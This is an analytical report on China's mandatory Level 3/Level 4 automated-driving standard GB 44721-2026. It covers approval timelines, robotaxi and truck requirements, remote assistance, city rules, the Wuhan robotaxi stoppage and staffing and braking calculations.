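GB 44721-2026 overlaps with this test, since its spring draft already required systems to obey traffic law. But lawful driving and safe driving are not always the same. If a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid line, a competent driver might wait for a gap and cross the line, while a system that never crosses solid lines would stay behind the lorry until someone towed it away. A company needs to know whether the police test allows such exceptions, because the car can't behave differently for each examiner.

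The test is unlikely to apply by July 2027. The project began on 27 January 2026 with an 18-month schedule, and the standard would take effect twelve months after publication. If the ministry keeps to its schedule, the test would apply from the summer of 2028, about when already approved models must meet GB 44721-2026.

Companies can prepare with a voluntary standard from the China Road Traffic Safety Association, *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统道路通行规定符合性模拟仿真测试要求及方法* (2025), on testing traffic-rule compliance in simulation. The police ministry's road-safety research centre drafted it with Baidu and others, so it may reflect the ministry's approach. It refers to the national standards for road signs, markings and traffic lights. A developer could begin by checking that its system recognises every sign, marking and light in those standards.

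### Getting tested before July 2027

A company also needs a test body that has time to test its vehicles. MIIT's announcement does not name the bodies that may run the confirmatory tests or give the number of vehicles they can handle, so it is unclear whether there will be a shortage of testing capacity.

The earlier approval pilot gives a rough idea of how long approval might take. Yin and Gong report that MIIT and three other ministries selected nine consortia in June 2024, and that MIIT approved the first two models 18 months later, in December 2025, with limits on their top speed and the roads they could use. At that pace, a company that started in September 2026 would finish in March 2028. The new procedure may be quicker because the pilot had no mandatory standard, but the new inspection covers more.

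Demand for testing will probably come in waves. Some carmakers will want results for new models soon after 1 July 2027, and carmakers with already approved models have to comply a year later. The mandatory Level 2 standard starts in January 2027 and affects far more cars. If the same organisations test those cars too, Level 3 and Level 4 projects will compete with Level 2 projects for tracks and engineers.

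Carmakers with a road-testing permit still have to queue for a test body. In July 2026 Beijing gave the Xiangjie G9 a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, but its maker still has to turn the results into evidence for national approval. Carmakers should ask several test bodies now for available dates, the length of a full test programme and the price of a repeat. They should also reserve time for at least one repeat, because a car that fails in May 2027 may otherwise have to wait behind those already booked for July.

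## What robotaxi companies must change

A robotaxi's system must handle everything that a Level 3 maker may still leave to the person in the driver's seat. The final text has separate Level 4 requirements for the driving task, remote assistance and human-machine interaction, according to *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标* (ChinaAET, 2026). Most of the detail below comes from the 2026 drafts.

### Driving with nobody to hand over to

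As drafted, a Level 4 system has to cope with roadworks, wrong-way vehicles and pedestrians.

Suppose cones close one lane of a two-way street and push traffic across the solid centre line, while a worker with a flag lets each direction through in turn. The system has to treat the cones as the edge of a temporary lane, cross a line it normally never crosses, and understand the flag. If it can do everything except understand the flag, the car holds up the queue behind it. A maker could exclude such sites from the operating conditions, but then the car must recognise them early enough to take another road, even if a site opened that morning and is not yet on any map.

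A wrong-way vehicle is hard to avoid because it approaches so quickly. If a robotaxi and an oncoming car both travel at 50 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 27.8 metres a second. A robotaxi that reacts in 0.6 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 75 metres of clear road to stop by the time the other car reaches it. Even then it may be hit, because the other driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. The system therefore needs to be able to move aside as well as brake, and it has to check the lane beside it first.

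Robotaxis meet pedestrians at the kerb more often than private cars do, because they stop there dozens of times a day. Without a driver to check the mirror before a passenger opens the door into a cycle lane, the system has to protect cyclists, for instance by keeping the door locked until a bicycle has passed. It also has to detect collisions, since nobody on board may be watching the road. The ride company Hello began a robotaxi trial in Zhuzhou in August 2025. FintecDaily reports that one of its cars hit something in November and did not stop at once, and that another dragged a pedestrian underneath it in December. Hello then suspended the service.

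### Stopping in a safe area

At Level 4, the minimal risk manoeuvre has to end in a safe area clear of traffic, not just at the roadside. Sun Hang described this to Tang as the *goal* of the manoeuvre, so the final text may allow a stop in the lane when the car can no longer steer. A company should read the clause before relying on that exception in its design.

In a city, much of the roadside is not a safe area. A car that leaves its lane but stops across a fire-station exit, in a cycle lane or at the mouth of a junction still blocks other road users. The system needs to identify usable stopping places, and to find another if a delivery van has taken the first.

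The manoeuvre can also last much longer than at Level 3. If a car develops a fault on an elevated road with no shoulder, 1.5 km from the next exit, it needs three minutes to get there at 30 km/h. The backup steering, brakes, computer and sensors must work throughout. A backup designed to move a car across two lanes of expressway in 15 seconds may not have enough power or good enough sensors for this.

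### Passengers who stand

The drafts also set comfort limits for vehicles that carry standing passengers. An ordinary robotaxi has seats and belts for everyone, so these limits mainly affect driverless shuttles and buses, which some robotaxi companies also run.

Firm braking can make a passenger standing in the aisle fall, so a shuttle has to plan its stops earlier. From 40 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 12 metres. At 1.5 m/s², an invented but plausible limit for standing passengers, it needs 41 metres. The limit presumably applies to planned driving and not to emergencies, but a late reaction can turn a planned stop into an emergency, in which the vehicle either hits something or brakes hard enough to throw its passengers to the floor. A company that moves its driving software from a taxi to a shuttle should therefore recalculate the detection range and following distance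 as well as soften the braking.

### Help from a distance

Robotaxi companies employ people who watch the cars over a mobile connection and help when one gets stuck. The drafts did not forbid this remote assistance, but they did not let the system rely on it to perform the driving task. The final text regulates remote assistance.

A remote operator can either advise a robotaxi or drive it. Suppose a removal van blocks a narrow street. The robotaxi stops and sends pictures to an operator, who advises that it may pass on the left. The system still drives the car: it chooses the speed, checks for oncoming bicycles and waits if one appears. If the operator drives the car past the van with a wheel and pedals, safe control depends on the connection. With a total delay of half a second, a car at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres before the operator's command takes effect, in addition to the distance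 it covers while the operator reacts.

A company can test whether its robotaxi relies on remote assistance by cutting the connection at the worst moment. If the car stays in the middle of the road instead of carrying on or reaching a safe area alone, it relies on that help.

That reliance can build up even when each request looks harmless. If 1,000 cars each drive 200 km a day over 16 hours and request advice once every 50 km, the operators answer 4,000 requests a day. In a ten-minute outage, about 42 cars would request advice and get no reply, and each would need somewhere to wait. A safety case should therefore specify how often and where the cars request help, and what they do if nobody answers.

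### Who has to comply

The standard's duties, including the development tests that Tang and Zhou mention, fall on the vehicle manufacturer. But many robotaxi companies only supply the driving system and run the service, while a carmaker builds the car.

These companies therefore know the most about how the cars drive, but the carmaker has to answer for it when it applies for approval. A supplier of an ordinary Level 3 system hands it over for the carmaker's customers to use, whereas a robotaxi company keeps the cars, runs the computers they connect to and decides each morning where they drive. The carmaker may have sold it a thousand vehicles, a small order for a large manufacturer, and is responsible for them for as long as they last. The carmaker therefore has good reason to ask for extensive rights or to decline the business.

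The companies had announced the pairings in the table by 2025, except XPeng's, and may have added others since. XPeng's pairing comes from Monika (2026), *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*.

| Company | Who builds the car | What they most need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Jiangling, for the RT6 | What each car does when Baidu's cloud fails, and Jiangling's access to the findings on past failures |
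| Pony.ai | Toyota's joint venture with GAC, GAC's Aion brand and BAIC's Arcfox brand | How a fault found in one maker's car reaches the other makers, and which evidence all of them can share |
| WeRide | Farizon, Geely's commercial-vehicle brand, for the GXR | Who answers for the changes that turn a van platform into a driverless taxi |
| XPeng | XPeng | What its partners must do when they run the fleets |

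Pony.ai probably has the most paperwork, because each carmaker that builds its cars needs its own safety case, even if the same software drives them all. Sharing one analysis of the driving software would save work, but competing carmakers would have to accept the same document.

XPeng makes both the car and the driving system, so it can write the safety case without a partner. But Monika reports that it intends to sell vehicles, technology services and a platform, and to leave the running of large local fleets to other operators. XPeng then has to answer for cars even though those operators clean the cameras and attend to breakdowns. Its contracts with them should give it the operating data and the right to halt a fleet.

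China's 2023 national pilot provides a model for such agreements. The carmaker and the company that uses the vehicles (the user) apply together and must sign an agreement. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude that a robotaxi company could in principle be the user, whose duties include monitoring the vehicles in real time, managing the safety staff, protecting data and bearing responsibility for accidents. However, the pilot does not allow a driverless service, because it requires a safety officer in the driver's seat during road use.

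At Level 4, the new standard puts the duty to prove the vehicle safe entirely on the carmaker. *为自动驾驶系好安全带* (Economic Daily, 2026) overstates this by asserting that all safety responsibility shifts to the carmaker. A technical standard does not decide who compensates an injured cyclist, and in practice the carmaker will try to recover its costs from the robotaxi company under their contract.

### The Wuhan stoppage

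On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stalled on roads across Wuhan. San Vicente (2026) puts the number at about a hundred in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Kim (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, cites Chinese reports of dozens, some of them on main and elevated roads. The traffic police said that a system fault was the likely cause and that nobody was hurt, although Kim also mentions reports of rear-end collisions.

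Some passengers reached an agent more easily than others. FintecDaily quotes one passenger who said his car jerked as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said to stay belted in because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds, who said there was a network fault. The passenger then got out and walked away. The system cut off another passenger's emergency calls several times, and he had to call the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

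Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. By 3 August passengers could again hail cars in three districts, though some users in one district, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car. The city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. In early September FintecDaily noted that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

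No cause has been published, so outsiders cannot tell which rule the cars would have broken if GB 44721-2026 had applied. At least three explanations fit the reports of a network fault or cloud failure.

| Possible cause | What the cars should have done | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| They lost contact with the cloud | Driven on, or gone to a safe area, by themselves | The limit on remote assistance; the minimal risk manoeuvre |
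| The cloud sent them faulty maps, data or software | Rejected the data, or left the road using a backup that did not need it | The safety case; the software-update standard, GB 44496-2024 |
| A safety check told them all to stop | Stopped clear of traffic | The conditions that trigger the manoeuvre, and where it ends |

Whatever made the cars stop, they stopped in traffic, so the standard's Level 4 goal of reaching a safe area clear of traffic matters in every row. An unnamed industry insider defended the cars to the news site The Paper, calling the stop a deliberate safety strategy and comparing it with Waymo's cars in San Francisco, which stood still when a power cut disabled the traffic lights in December 2025. Under Sun's description of the new rule, that defence would not be enough, because the cars would also have to get clear of traffic unless the fault left them unable to move.

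The standard seems to offer much less help with the number of cars that stopped. Inspectors approve one type of vehicle, and a confirmatory test can show that a single car reaches a lay-by. If 100 cars need to stop and the lay-by holds three, the other 97 cannot use it. Kim cites an analysis by the Chinese technology site 36Kr, which found that a safe stop can be right for each vehicle and still endanger the city when dozens stop together.

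The safety management system might fill part of this gap, since a manufacturer has to manage risks that arise in use. After Wuhan, a safety case that omits the simultaneous failure of a whole fleet would be hard to defend. A sensible design would limit how many cars depend on one server, release updates to a few cars first, and let each car finish its trip before it goes out of service. But much of this happens on the robotaxi company's computers, which the carmaker doesn't own or build. MIIT's summary also doesn't cover how many emergency calls a hotline must handle at once, how fast crews must clear the road, or whether a company has to publish the cause of a failure.

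On 18 August Baidu updated the notice in its ride-hailing app, which now describes the technology as still in testing and lists network faults, communication failures, hacking and power failures among the known risks. Passengers accept these risks when they order a ride. The notice may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but other road users, such as a driver who comes round a bend and finds a stationary robotaxi, have not accepted the risks. The standard forbids unreasonable risk to them as well, and a company that lists network faults as a known risk would struggle to justify leaving them out of its safety case.

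#### The freeze on new permits

The failure also hurt companies that had no part in it. China stopped granting robotaxi test permits for nearly three months, and MIIT was among the bodies that reviewed the whole industry, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). Permits resumed in July, but each city first had to carry out its own safety assessment. Momenta was among the first to receive one, which lets it test Level 4 cars in Shenzhen but not run a commercial service without a safety driver.

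Type approval under the new standard would not have protected Momenta from the freeze, because city permits are separate. A robotaxi company should keep enough cash to survive if a competitor's failure stops it from expanding for a few months.

### What the cities require

The main rules on remote staff and help at the roadside come from the cities. The table draws on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

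| Place | Remote staff | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from 30 October 2026 | One safety officer per car; up to three cars each with approval | Help within 15 minutes if a driverless car cannot continue |
| Chongqing, from 1 November 2026 | Safety officers may take over a vehicle through a cloud platform | Manufacturers must assess driving on steep, winding roads and in tunnels, rain and fog |
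| Jiangmen, from 25 September 2026 | At least one officer for three cars | For paid passenger pilots, 200,000 km of tests, 100,000 km of demonstrations and 10,000 passengers carried |
| Pingshan district, Shenzhen, from May 2026 | The company must be able to intervene remotely or arrange for human control | Generally 8,000 km of driverless tests before the first driverless demonstration |

Shanghai's ratio and its 15-minute rule apply to tests and demonstrations without a safety officer in the car. For a fully commercial service, the city also requires the vehicle to be in MIIT's catalogue of approved products and have a normal registration, and the operator to hold the usual transport licences. The national standard will apply to Shanghai's robotaxis through that catalogue.

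The city's sequence fits the national rule well. If a driverless car fails or leaves its operating conditions, it must first carry out its own minimal risk manoeuvre, and then the remote officer helps. If the car still can't continue, the company must send people to the scene within 15 minutes. The English summary doesn't make clear whether they must set out or arrive in that time, so a company should plan for them to arrive within 15 minutes until it has checked the Chinese text.

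Another Shanghai rule requires companies to send operating data continuously to a city platform and suspend their activities if the transmission fails. If every car responded to an outage by immediately stopping where it was, the rule would cause another stoppage like the one in Wuhan. The company should agree with the city in advance that "suspend" means taking no new passengers, finishing the current trip and parking.

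### Where city and national rules may conflict

Chongqing's rule is broader than the drafts' idea of remote assistance because it covers an officer taking over a vehicle, not just advising it. The two need not conflict, since the national standard concerns what the automated driving system can do unaided, and a city may allow a person to drive the car once the system has stopped it safely. For example, a remote driver could move a stranded car out of a tunnel before a repair crew arrived.

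The conflict arises if the company relies on that person. Suppose it claims in its safety case that a robotaxi can handle a landslide on a mountain road because an officer in Chongqing takes over remotely. The city's rules may allow this, but the claim should fail the national review because the system relies on remote help for the driving task. The company could exclude such roads, or show that the car recognises the obstruction and reaches a safe area before anyone intervenes. It can still describe the officer in its safety case as an extra measure, provided no essential claim depends on the officer.

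A carmaker might also gain national approval for a car that accepts remote advice but can't be steered remotely, since this removes one route for hackers. Pingshan requires companies to be able to intervene remotely or arrange for human control as necessary, so its officials would have to decide whether advice plus a repair crew is enough. A robotaxi company should collect the rules of every city on its expansion plan before the carmaker finalizes the design, because adding remote driving later may change the approved type.

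Software fixes may need two reviews. In Shanghai, the city's working group must approve software updates during demonstration operation before the company installs them, and the carmaker must separately decide whether each one affects national type approval. After a fault like the one in Wuhan, the fleet may stand idle until both reviews are finished. Preparing one set of test results for both reviews would shorten the wait.

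Cities also set rules for what companies must do after an accident. Shanghai requires them to suspend the relevant activities at once after a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, or after an event with "major social impact". They must report within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days. A hundred robotaxis blocking the city's elevated roads would surely count as having major social impact, even if nobody was hurt. Five days is little time to find a fault in a cloud system, so companies need to have logging in place beforehand.

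### Fleets and current permits

FintecDaily reported in September 2026 that Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 vehicles. Apollo Go operated in 28 cities worldwide, so its fleet total does not show how many cars any one city had to supervise.

Permits range from tests to trial services. Pan (2026) reports in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* that in August passengers in Shanghai's Jinqiao area could hail robotaxis with no one in the driver's seat. In October Guangzhou approved XPeng's Level 4 demonstration operations throughout the city, though only for a trial. Monika reports that XPeng's service, YOYO, initially accepts only passengers with invitation codes, and that the company will use the trial to measure how busy the cars are and what each trip costs.

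### Staffing a fleet of 1,000 cars

A company with 1,000 driverless cars on the road needs 1,000 remote officers on duty at a ratio of one officer to one car (1:1), or 334 at 1:3. It has to employ far more than that because officers work in shifts and take days off. The estimates below assume that each officer works 230 eight-hour days and costs 100,000 yuan a year, and that each car makes 20 trips a day. The cost is an invented round figure, and the number of trips is the peak daily average FintecDaily gives for Apollo Go in Wuhan.

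| | 1:1 | 1:3 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers on duty at once | 1,000 | 334 |
| Officers employed, service of 16 hours a day | About 3,170 | About 1,060 |
| Officers employed, service around the clock | About 4,760 | About 1,590 |
| Cost per trip, service of 16 hours a day | About 43 yuan | About 15 yuan |
| Cost per trip, service around the clock | About 65 yuan | About 22 yuan |

With one officer in an office for each car (1:1), the company needs as much labour as it would with a driver in every car for the same hours. Even with one officer for three cars (1:3), officers' pay would take up a large part of the fare for a short city trip. If a fifth of the cars are charging or in the workshop at any time, the company needs a fifth fewer officers, but the conclusion stays the same. Apollo Go's individual cars in Wuhan had reportedly become profitable, which would be hard to achieve with one officer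 per car.

Training adds to the cost of remote officers. Jiangmen requires each officer to complete 40 hours of professional training and spend 50 hours operating test vehicles by remote control. For 1,590 officers, that comes to about 143,000 hours, or 78 working years. Anyone hired to replace an officer who leaves would need the same training.

The ratio is also a poor guide to what happens in an emergency. If 100 cars stop at once and each needs five minutes of an officer's attention, 34 officers need about 15 minutes to handle them all, provided that their own connection works. Repair crews are a tighter limit, because a crew that needs ten minutes to reach a car can attend only one within the 15 minutes Shanghai allows. The 100 stranded cars would therefore need about 100 crews. No company will keep that many on standby, and it is cheaper to build cars that get themselves off the road.

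Shanghai requires one officer per car at first and allows one for every three cars only after an application, so a company should budget for the higher staffing first. Records of how often officers had to intervene, and what the cars did while waiting for them, would support an application for the lower ratio. The carmaker needs the same records to show in its safety case that the system does not rely on those officers.

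## What truck makers must change

Truck makers must meet the same common requirements as carmakers, including the safety case and the confirmatory tests. A truck must also meet the separate requirements for either Level 3 on expressways or Level 4. LexisNexis China lists both sets of requirements among the June draft's additions.

These requirements are harder to meet with an articulated truck, which can weigh 49 tonnes, needs a much longer distance to stop than a car and bends in the middle. For trucks, the competent and attentive driver is presumably a trained truck driver, who leaves longer gaps and slows down before a descent. On a 4% downhill slope at 80 km/h, gravity supplies about 430 kW to a 49-tonne truck. Air and rolling resistance absorb only part of that, and the wheel brakes would soon overheat if they had to absorb the rest. The system therefore has to use the engine brake or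 retarder, as a good driver would.

### Every trailer the truck may pull

A tractor's maker must also show that the system is safe with each kind of trailer the tractor may pull, because GB 44721-2026 does not cover trailers, which are a separate vehicle category (O). But a haulier may hook up a different trailer every day, and the tractor's maker did not build it or service its brakes.

No single trailer is the worst case for everything:

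| Manoeuvre | Trailer likely to cause most trouble | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Fully loaded bulk trailer | It is heaviest, and its brakes may already be hot |
| Braking on a wet bend | Empty box trailer | With little weight on its wheels, it can slide outwards |
| Sudden lane change | Half-full tanker | The liquid surges sideways and can tip it over |
| Crossing a windy bridge | Empty high-sided trailer | The wind can push it out of its lane |

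Five kinds of trailer, three loads and two road surfaces make 30 combinations, so 20 runs of each would take 600 runs for one manoeuvre. A maker could test the worst trailer for each manoeuvre on the track and cover the others in simulation. It could also limit the operating conditions to, say, container trailers with electronic brakes. The tractor would then have to identify its trailer and prevent automated driving from starting with any other type.

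The trailer also blocks the view to the rear. A car beside its back wheels may be 15 metres behind the cab, and a truck would lose any sensors fitted to the trailer when it changed trailers. Truck makers can mount rear-facing sensors on the corners of the cab instead, but pods that stick out 10 centimetres on each side widen a 2.55-metre truck to 2.75 metres. The allowance for sensors in the revised size limits, GB 1589-2026, therefore matters more to truck makers than to most carmakers.

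SESEC reported that the June draft of the size limits also introduced a category for streamlined tractors and gave already approved models a seven-month grace period. If the final text keeps that period, trucks already on sale must meet the size limits about half a year before GB 44721-2026.

### Stopping from 90 km/h

At 90 km/h, a truck covers 25 metres a second. It needs 78 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 104 metres at 3 m/s². A truck in good condition should brake harder than this on a dry, level road, but hot brakes, rain or a descent can easily reduce its deceleration to these rates.

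The June draft sets a detection distance of 50 metres at 60 km/h and 130 metres at 120 km/h, and the distance at 90 km/h lies somewhere between them. Linear interpolation gives 90 metres. A vehicle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs almost exactly the draft's 130 metres to stop from 120 km/h, and 75 metres to stop from 90 km/h. Truck makers should take the exact distance from the final text and check whether it sets separate distances for heavy vehicles.

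With 75 metres of warning, a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² hits the obstacle even if it reacts instantly. With 90 metres, it can stop if it starts braking within about half a second. At 3 m/s², it can't stop in either distance.

Trucks also take a moment to start slowing down, because most have air brakes, which need time to build pressure. The table allows a total of one second for detecting the obstacle, deciding to brake and building pressure.

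| Deceleration | Distance to stop from 90 km/h, including one second's delay | Top speed with 75 m of detection | Top speed with 90 m of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 88 m | 82 km/h | 91 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 103 m | 75 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 129 m | 66 km/h | 74 km/h |

To drive at 90 km/h in all these conditions, a truck therefore needs sensors that reach about 130 metres, the same range the draft required for a car at 120 km/h. A maker with shorter-range sensors has to accept a lower speed, and few hauliers will pay for a system that slows their trucks to 66 km/h whenever it rains. Like a car's system, a truck's should adapt its speed to the conditions, but it also has to estimate the truck's weight from how hard the motor works and check how well the brakes respond in ordinary use.

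UN Regulation No. 157, on which the Chinese drafters drew, at first covered only passenger cars so that it could be finished on time, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Korea's expert then pointed out that its deceleration values came from the brake regulation for cars, and suggested using the one for heavy vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, session report). An amendment later extended the regulation to goods vehicles and applied the heavy-vehicle minimum for service brakes, 5 m/s² (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*).

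A planned stop at 5 m/s² leaves a large braking reserve for a car that can brake at 8 m/s², but none for a truck that only just meets the heavy-vehicle minimum. The truck's system therefore has to plan much gentler stops, which requires it to detect obstacles from further away than the truck's shortest braking distance.

Following distance depends on the same figures. If a car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from 90 km/h, it stops in 39 metres. The truck needs 103 metres at 4 m/s², so it must keep a gap of 64 metres, or 2.6 seconds. If the truck brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 90 metres. China's traffic regulations require at least 50 metres on expressways at speeds below 100 km/h, so a system can obey the law and still follow too closely.

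Cars will cut into a 64-metre gap, and the truck then has to drop back, which delays it less than drivers tend to think. If each cut-in takes 32 metres from the gap, 100 of them set the truck back 3.2 km, or about two minutes. The danger is in the half-minute or so after each cut-in, before the gap has reopened, and the safety case has to cover that period.

Truck makers can also expect a separate rule on emergency braking. A consultation draft dated 31 March 2026, *重型汽车自动紧急制动系统技术要求及试验方法*, would replace the recommended standard for heavy vehicles with a mandatory one.

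### Stopping on the hard shoulder

Sun Hang mentioned no exception for trucks when he described the Level 3 roadside stop to Tang. Trucks mostly keep to the right-hand lanes, so they have fewer lanes to cross to reach the roadside.

A truck barely fits on the hard shoulder of a Chinese expressway. The shoulder is commonly 3 metres wide, which leaves a truck 2.55 metres wide only 45 centimetres to spare. If a trailer 13.75 metres long stands at an angle of 2 degrees to the road, its rear sticks out 48 centimetres further than its front, and one corner is in the traffic lane.

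The trailer straightens only as the tractor pulls it forward. If its wheels are 8 metres behind the coupling, its angle to the tractor halves about every 5.5 metres, so the truck must drive straight along the shoulder for about 17 metres to reduce the angle from 4 degrees to half a degree. A system that stops as soon as the cab has left the lane will leave the trailer in it. The maker needs to design the system to measure the trailer's angle and look for a longer free stretch than a car would need.

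On most heavy trucks, strong springs apply the parking brake and air pressure holds it off, so a truck that loses its air stops by itself, which engineers have long treated as the safe outcome. An automated truck may stop in a lane of moving traffic, so its maker has to show that after any single fault the truck will have enough air left to reach the shoulder.

### Where trucks drive themselves today

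Most of China's automated trucking still happens away from ordinary roads. In Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026), Bao Weidong of the truck maker Shaanxi Automobile said the two main commercial uses were driver assistance on long expressway routes and self-driving trucks in ports, mines and logistics parks.

Xinhua also cites a GlobalData count of 2,108 autonomous haul trucks in China in July 2025, out of 3,832 worldwide. These are mainly large dump trucks in open-cast mines. The standard probably doesn't apply to them, because it takes effect through type approval for road vehicles, and a dump truck that never leaves the mine doesn't need a number plate. But a maker does need type approval to sell an ordinary tipper for road use, even if the truck also works in a mine.

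Few automated trucks run on public roads, but suppliers are preparing for more. Ma (2026) reports in *Pony.ai’s autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization* that Pony.ai's fourth-generation Level 4 electric truck had entered mass production by August 2026 and was due to begin commercial operation within months. The company plans to deploy 500 to 1,000 trucks over two to three years in long-haul freight, bulk cargo and port logistics, and says the automated-driving hardware costs about 70% less than the previous generation's. Those three markets use different trailers, so the planned fleet will need several sets of evidence.

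At a trade fair in Hanover in September, Pony.ai showed a Level 4 electric truck developed with the carmaker GAC and said it was discussing road tests with European governments, according to AsiaOne's *China's Pony.ai unveils latest robotruck model as it targets European sales* (2026). A company representative told Yu and Qiu that the new standard would speed up the commercial launch of its Level 4 trucks, but gave no date for approval.

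Suppliers of passenger-car systems are also entering the commercial-vehicle market. On 29 October the supplier Zhuoyu launched a commercial-vehicle brand with seven industry partners, according to Gasgoo's *Commercial Vehicle Smart Driving Finally Welcomes Passenger Car Players* (2026). These suppliers will have to change every stopping distance in a system designed around a car's brakes.

#### Containers and convoys in Shanghai

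Shanghai has the most concrete target. In *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026), three city authorities aim for Level 4 vehicles to carry more than 800,000 TEU of freight by 2027. One TEU is a 20-foot container, so this equals about 400,000 of the common 40-foot ones. If the target is annual, that is roughly 1,100 loads a day, which 140 trucks could carry at eight loads each. The port of Shanghai handles more than 50 million TEU a year, so even meeting the target would involve less than 2% of its containers.

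Automated trucks at Shanghai's Yangshan port have driven in convoys with a person in the first and last vehicles. The plan is to move to single trucks with nobody on board.

Convoys save labour early, since five trucks need only two people. The trucks can also drive closer together if the leader signals by radio when it brakes. Suppose the leader brakes at 5 m/s² from 90 km/h and a more heavily loaded follower can brake at only 4 m/s². If the radio signal starts the follower's brakes within 0.1 seconds, a gap of 18 metres is enough. If the follower relies on its own sensors and takes a full second to start braking, the gap must be 41 metres. A convoy with 18-metre gaps is therefore unsafe from the moment the radio fails until the gaps have widened to 41 metres.

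MIIT's summary has no rule for convoys. But a following truck with nobody in it performs the whole driving task at Level 4, so its maker should expect inspectors to ask what the truck does when it loses contact with the lead truck. The operator can reduce the risk of a following truck hitting the one ahead by putting the truck with the weakest brakes in front.

### Keeping the driver or removing the driver

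A truck maker has to choose between a Level 3 truck that keeps its driver and a Level 4 truck that doesn't need one.

| | Level 3 on expressways | Level 4 between depots |
|---|---|---|
| Approval work | Driver monitoring, takeover requests and a stop at the roadside | A safe area large enough for the whole truck, and a system that never needs a driver |
| Labour saved | Little, unless one driver can replace two | The driver's wages, less the cost of remote staff and ground crews |
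| Routes | Expressways within the operating conditions, with a driver for the rest | Fixed routes that the authorities along the way have opened |

Level 3 is the smaller step in approval, but it does little to cut a haulier's wage bill. The driver must stay belted in the seat and fit to take over, so can't sleep in the bunk while the truck drives. Many long-distance trucks carry two drivers who take turns. A haulier could do without one of them only if the authorities counted hours under Level 3 as rest. That would be odd, because the driver must be ready to take over within seconds. Level 3 would still reduce fatigue and perhaps crashes, but a good Level 2 system already offers some of that with less approval work.

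Removing the driver may not save money either. Suppose a truck's two drivers together cost 240,000 yuan a year, and a remote officer costs 100,000, as in the robotaxi estimate. If each truck has its own officer on duty for 16 hours a day, the haulier needs about 3.2 officers per truck and pays 317,000 yuan, more than the drivers cost. If one officer covers three trucks, the cost falls to 106,000 yuan per truck and the haulier saves 134,000.

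Some of that saving pays the people who take over the driver's other jobs, such as coupling the trailer, checking the load and charging or refuelling. Chinese law also requires a warning sign at least 150 metres behind a vehicle that breaks down on an expressway, and a driverless truck has nobody on board to put one out.

The national pilot doesn't yet save these wages, because it requires a safety officer in the driver's seat, as Duan, Wang and colleagues explain. City rules are less strict, but long-distance freight crosses many jurisdictions. Chongqing's trial rules of May 2026, *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）*, let companies test Level 3 and higher systems on expressways within the municipality, but a truck driving from there to Shanghai would also have to cross Hubei, Anhui and Jiangsu. Shanghai's plan includes mutual recognition of test results in the Yangtze delta, which would help only with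 the last part of the journey.

Level 3 is probably the more realistic product for a maker that sells to general hauliers, even if customers pay for it mainly as a safety feature. Level 4 makes most sense on a short container route like the one from Yangshan to the mainland, which crosses a bridge of about 32 km. There, the maker can limit the truck to one family of trailers and survey every place where it might stop, and the operator can keep a repair crew at each end.

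## How companies and analysts judged the standard

Most people who commented publicly on the standard welcomed it, and most of them work for organisations that could profit from it. Commentators in June could read the whole approval draft. Those who praised the standard in early August could draw only on that draft and MIIT's summary, because the final text was not yet public.

| Speaker | Commented on | What the speaker may gain |
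|---|---|---|
| Rao Qing, chief architect for global solutions at Momenta | June draft | Momenta sells driving systems, and would sell more if approvals became routine |
| Jiang Han, senior researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Beijing think tank | June draft | Nothing obvious |
| Pony.ai, through an unnamed representative | August announcement | Investors' confidence, and fewer small rivals |
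| Gu Jianmin, Valeo China | August announcement | Valeo sells sensors and driver-monitoring equipment |
| He Zhiqi, executive vice-president of BYD | August announcement | BYD already promises to pay for some crashes, and rivals would have to be clearer about who is driving |
| Cui Dongshu, China Passenger Car Association | August announcement | The association is a branch of the car dealers' federation, whose members need buyers to trust the product |
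| Li Jun, Tsinghua University | August announcement | He researches automated-driving safety, which the standard makes more important |

The August reports by Xiao and Ge, by Yu and Qiu, and by the Economic Observer quoted no insurer, consumer group or foreign carmaker. The doubts came mainly from journalists and from outside lawyers, such as those at Sidley, who criticised the draft's vague wording.

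### Faster deployment

In June Rao Qing said that the draft marked a new phase of large-scale deployment built on a safety baseline, according to Ian. New robotaxi permits were still frozen at the time because of the stoppage in Wuhan. In August Pony.ai told Yu and Qiu that the standard gave the industry an authoritative exam syllabus and would bring the company's robotaxis and Level 4 trucks to market sooner. Gu told Xiao and Ge that the standard removes policy barriers to the legal use and mass production of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

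The standard can remove uncertainty, but "removes barriers" is an odd description of a rule that adds a long list of requirements. Until now, the route to national approval has been a pilot with nine consortia, and carmakers outside it could only guess what evidence MIIT would want. Those carmakers probably gain the most. The standard may slow down companies that were already close to approval, because they now have to write a safety case in the prescribed form.

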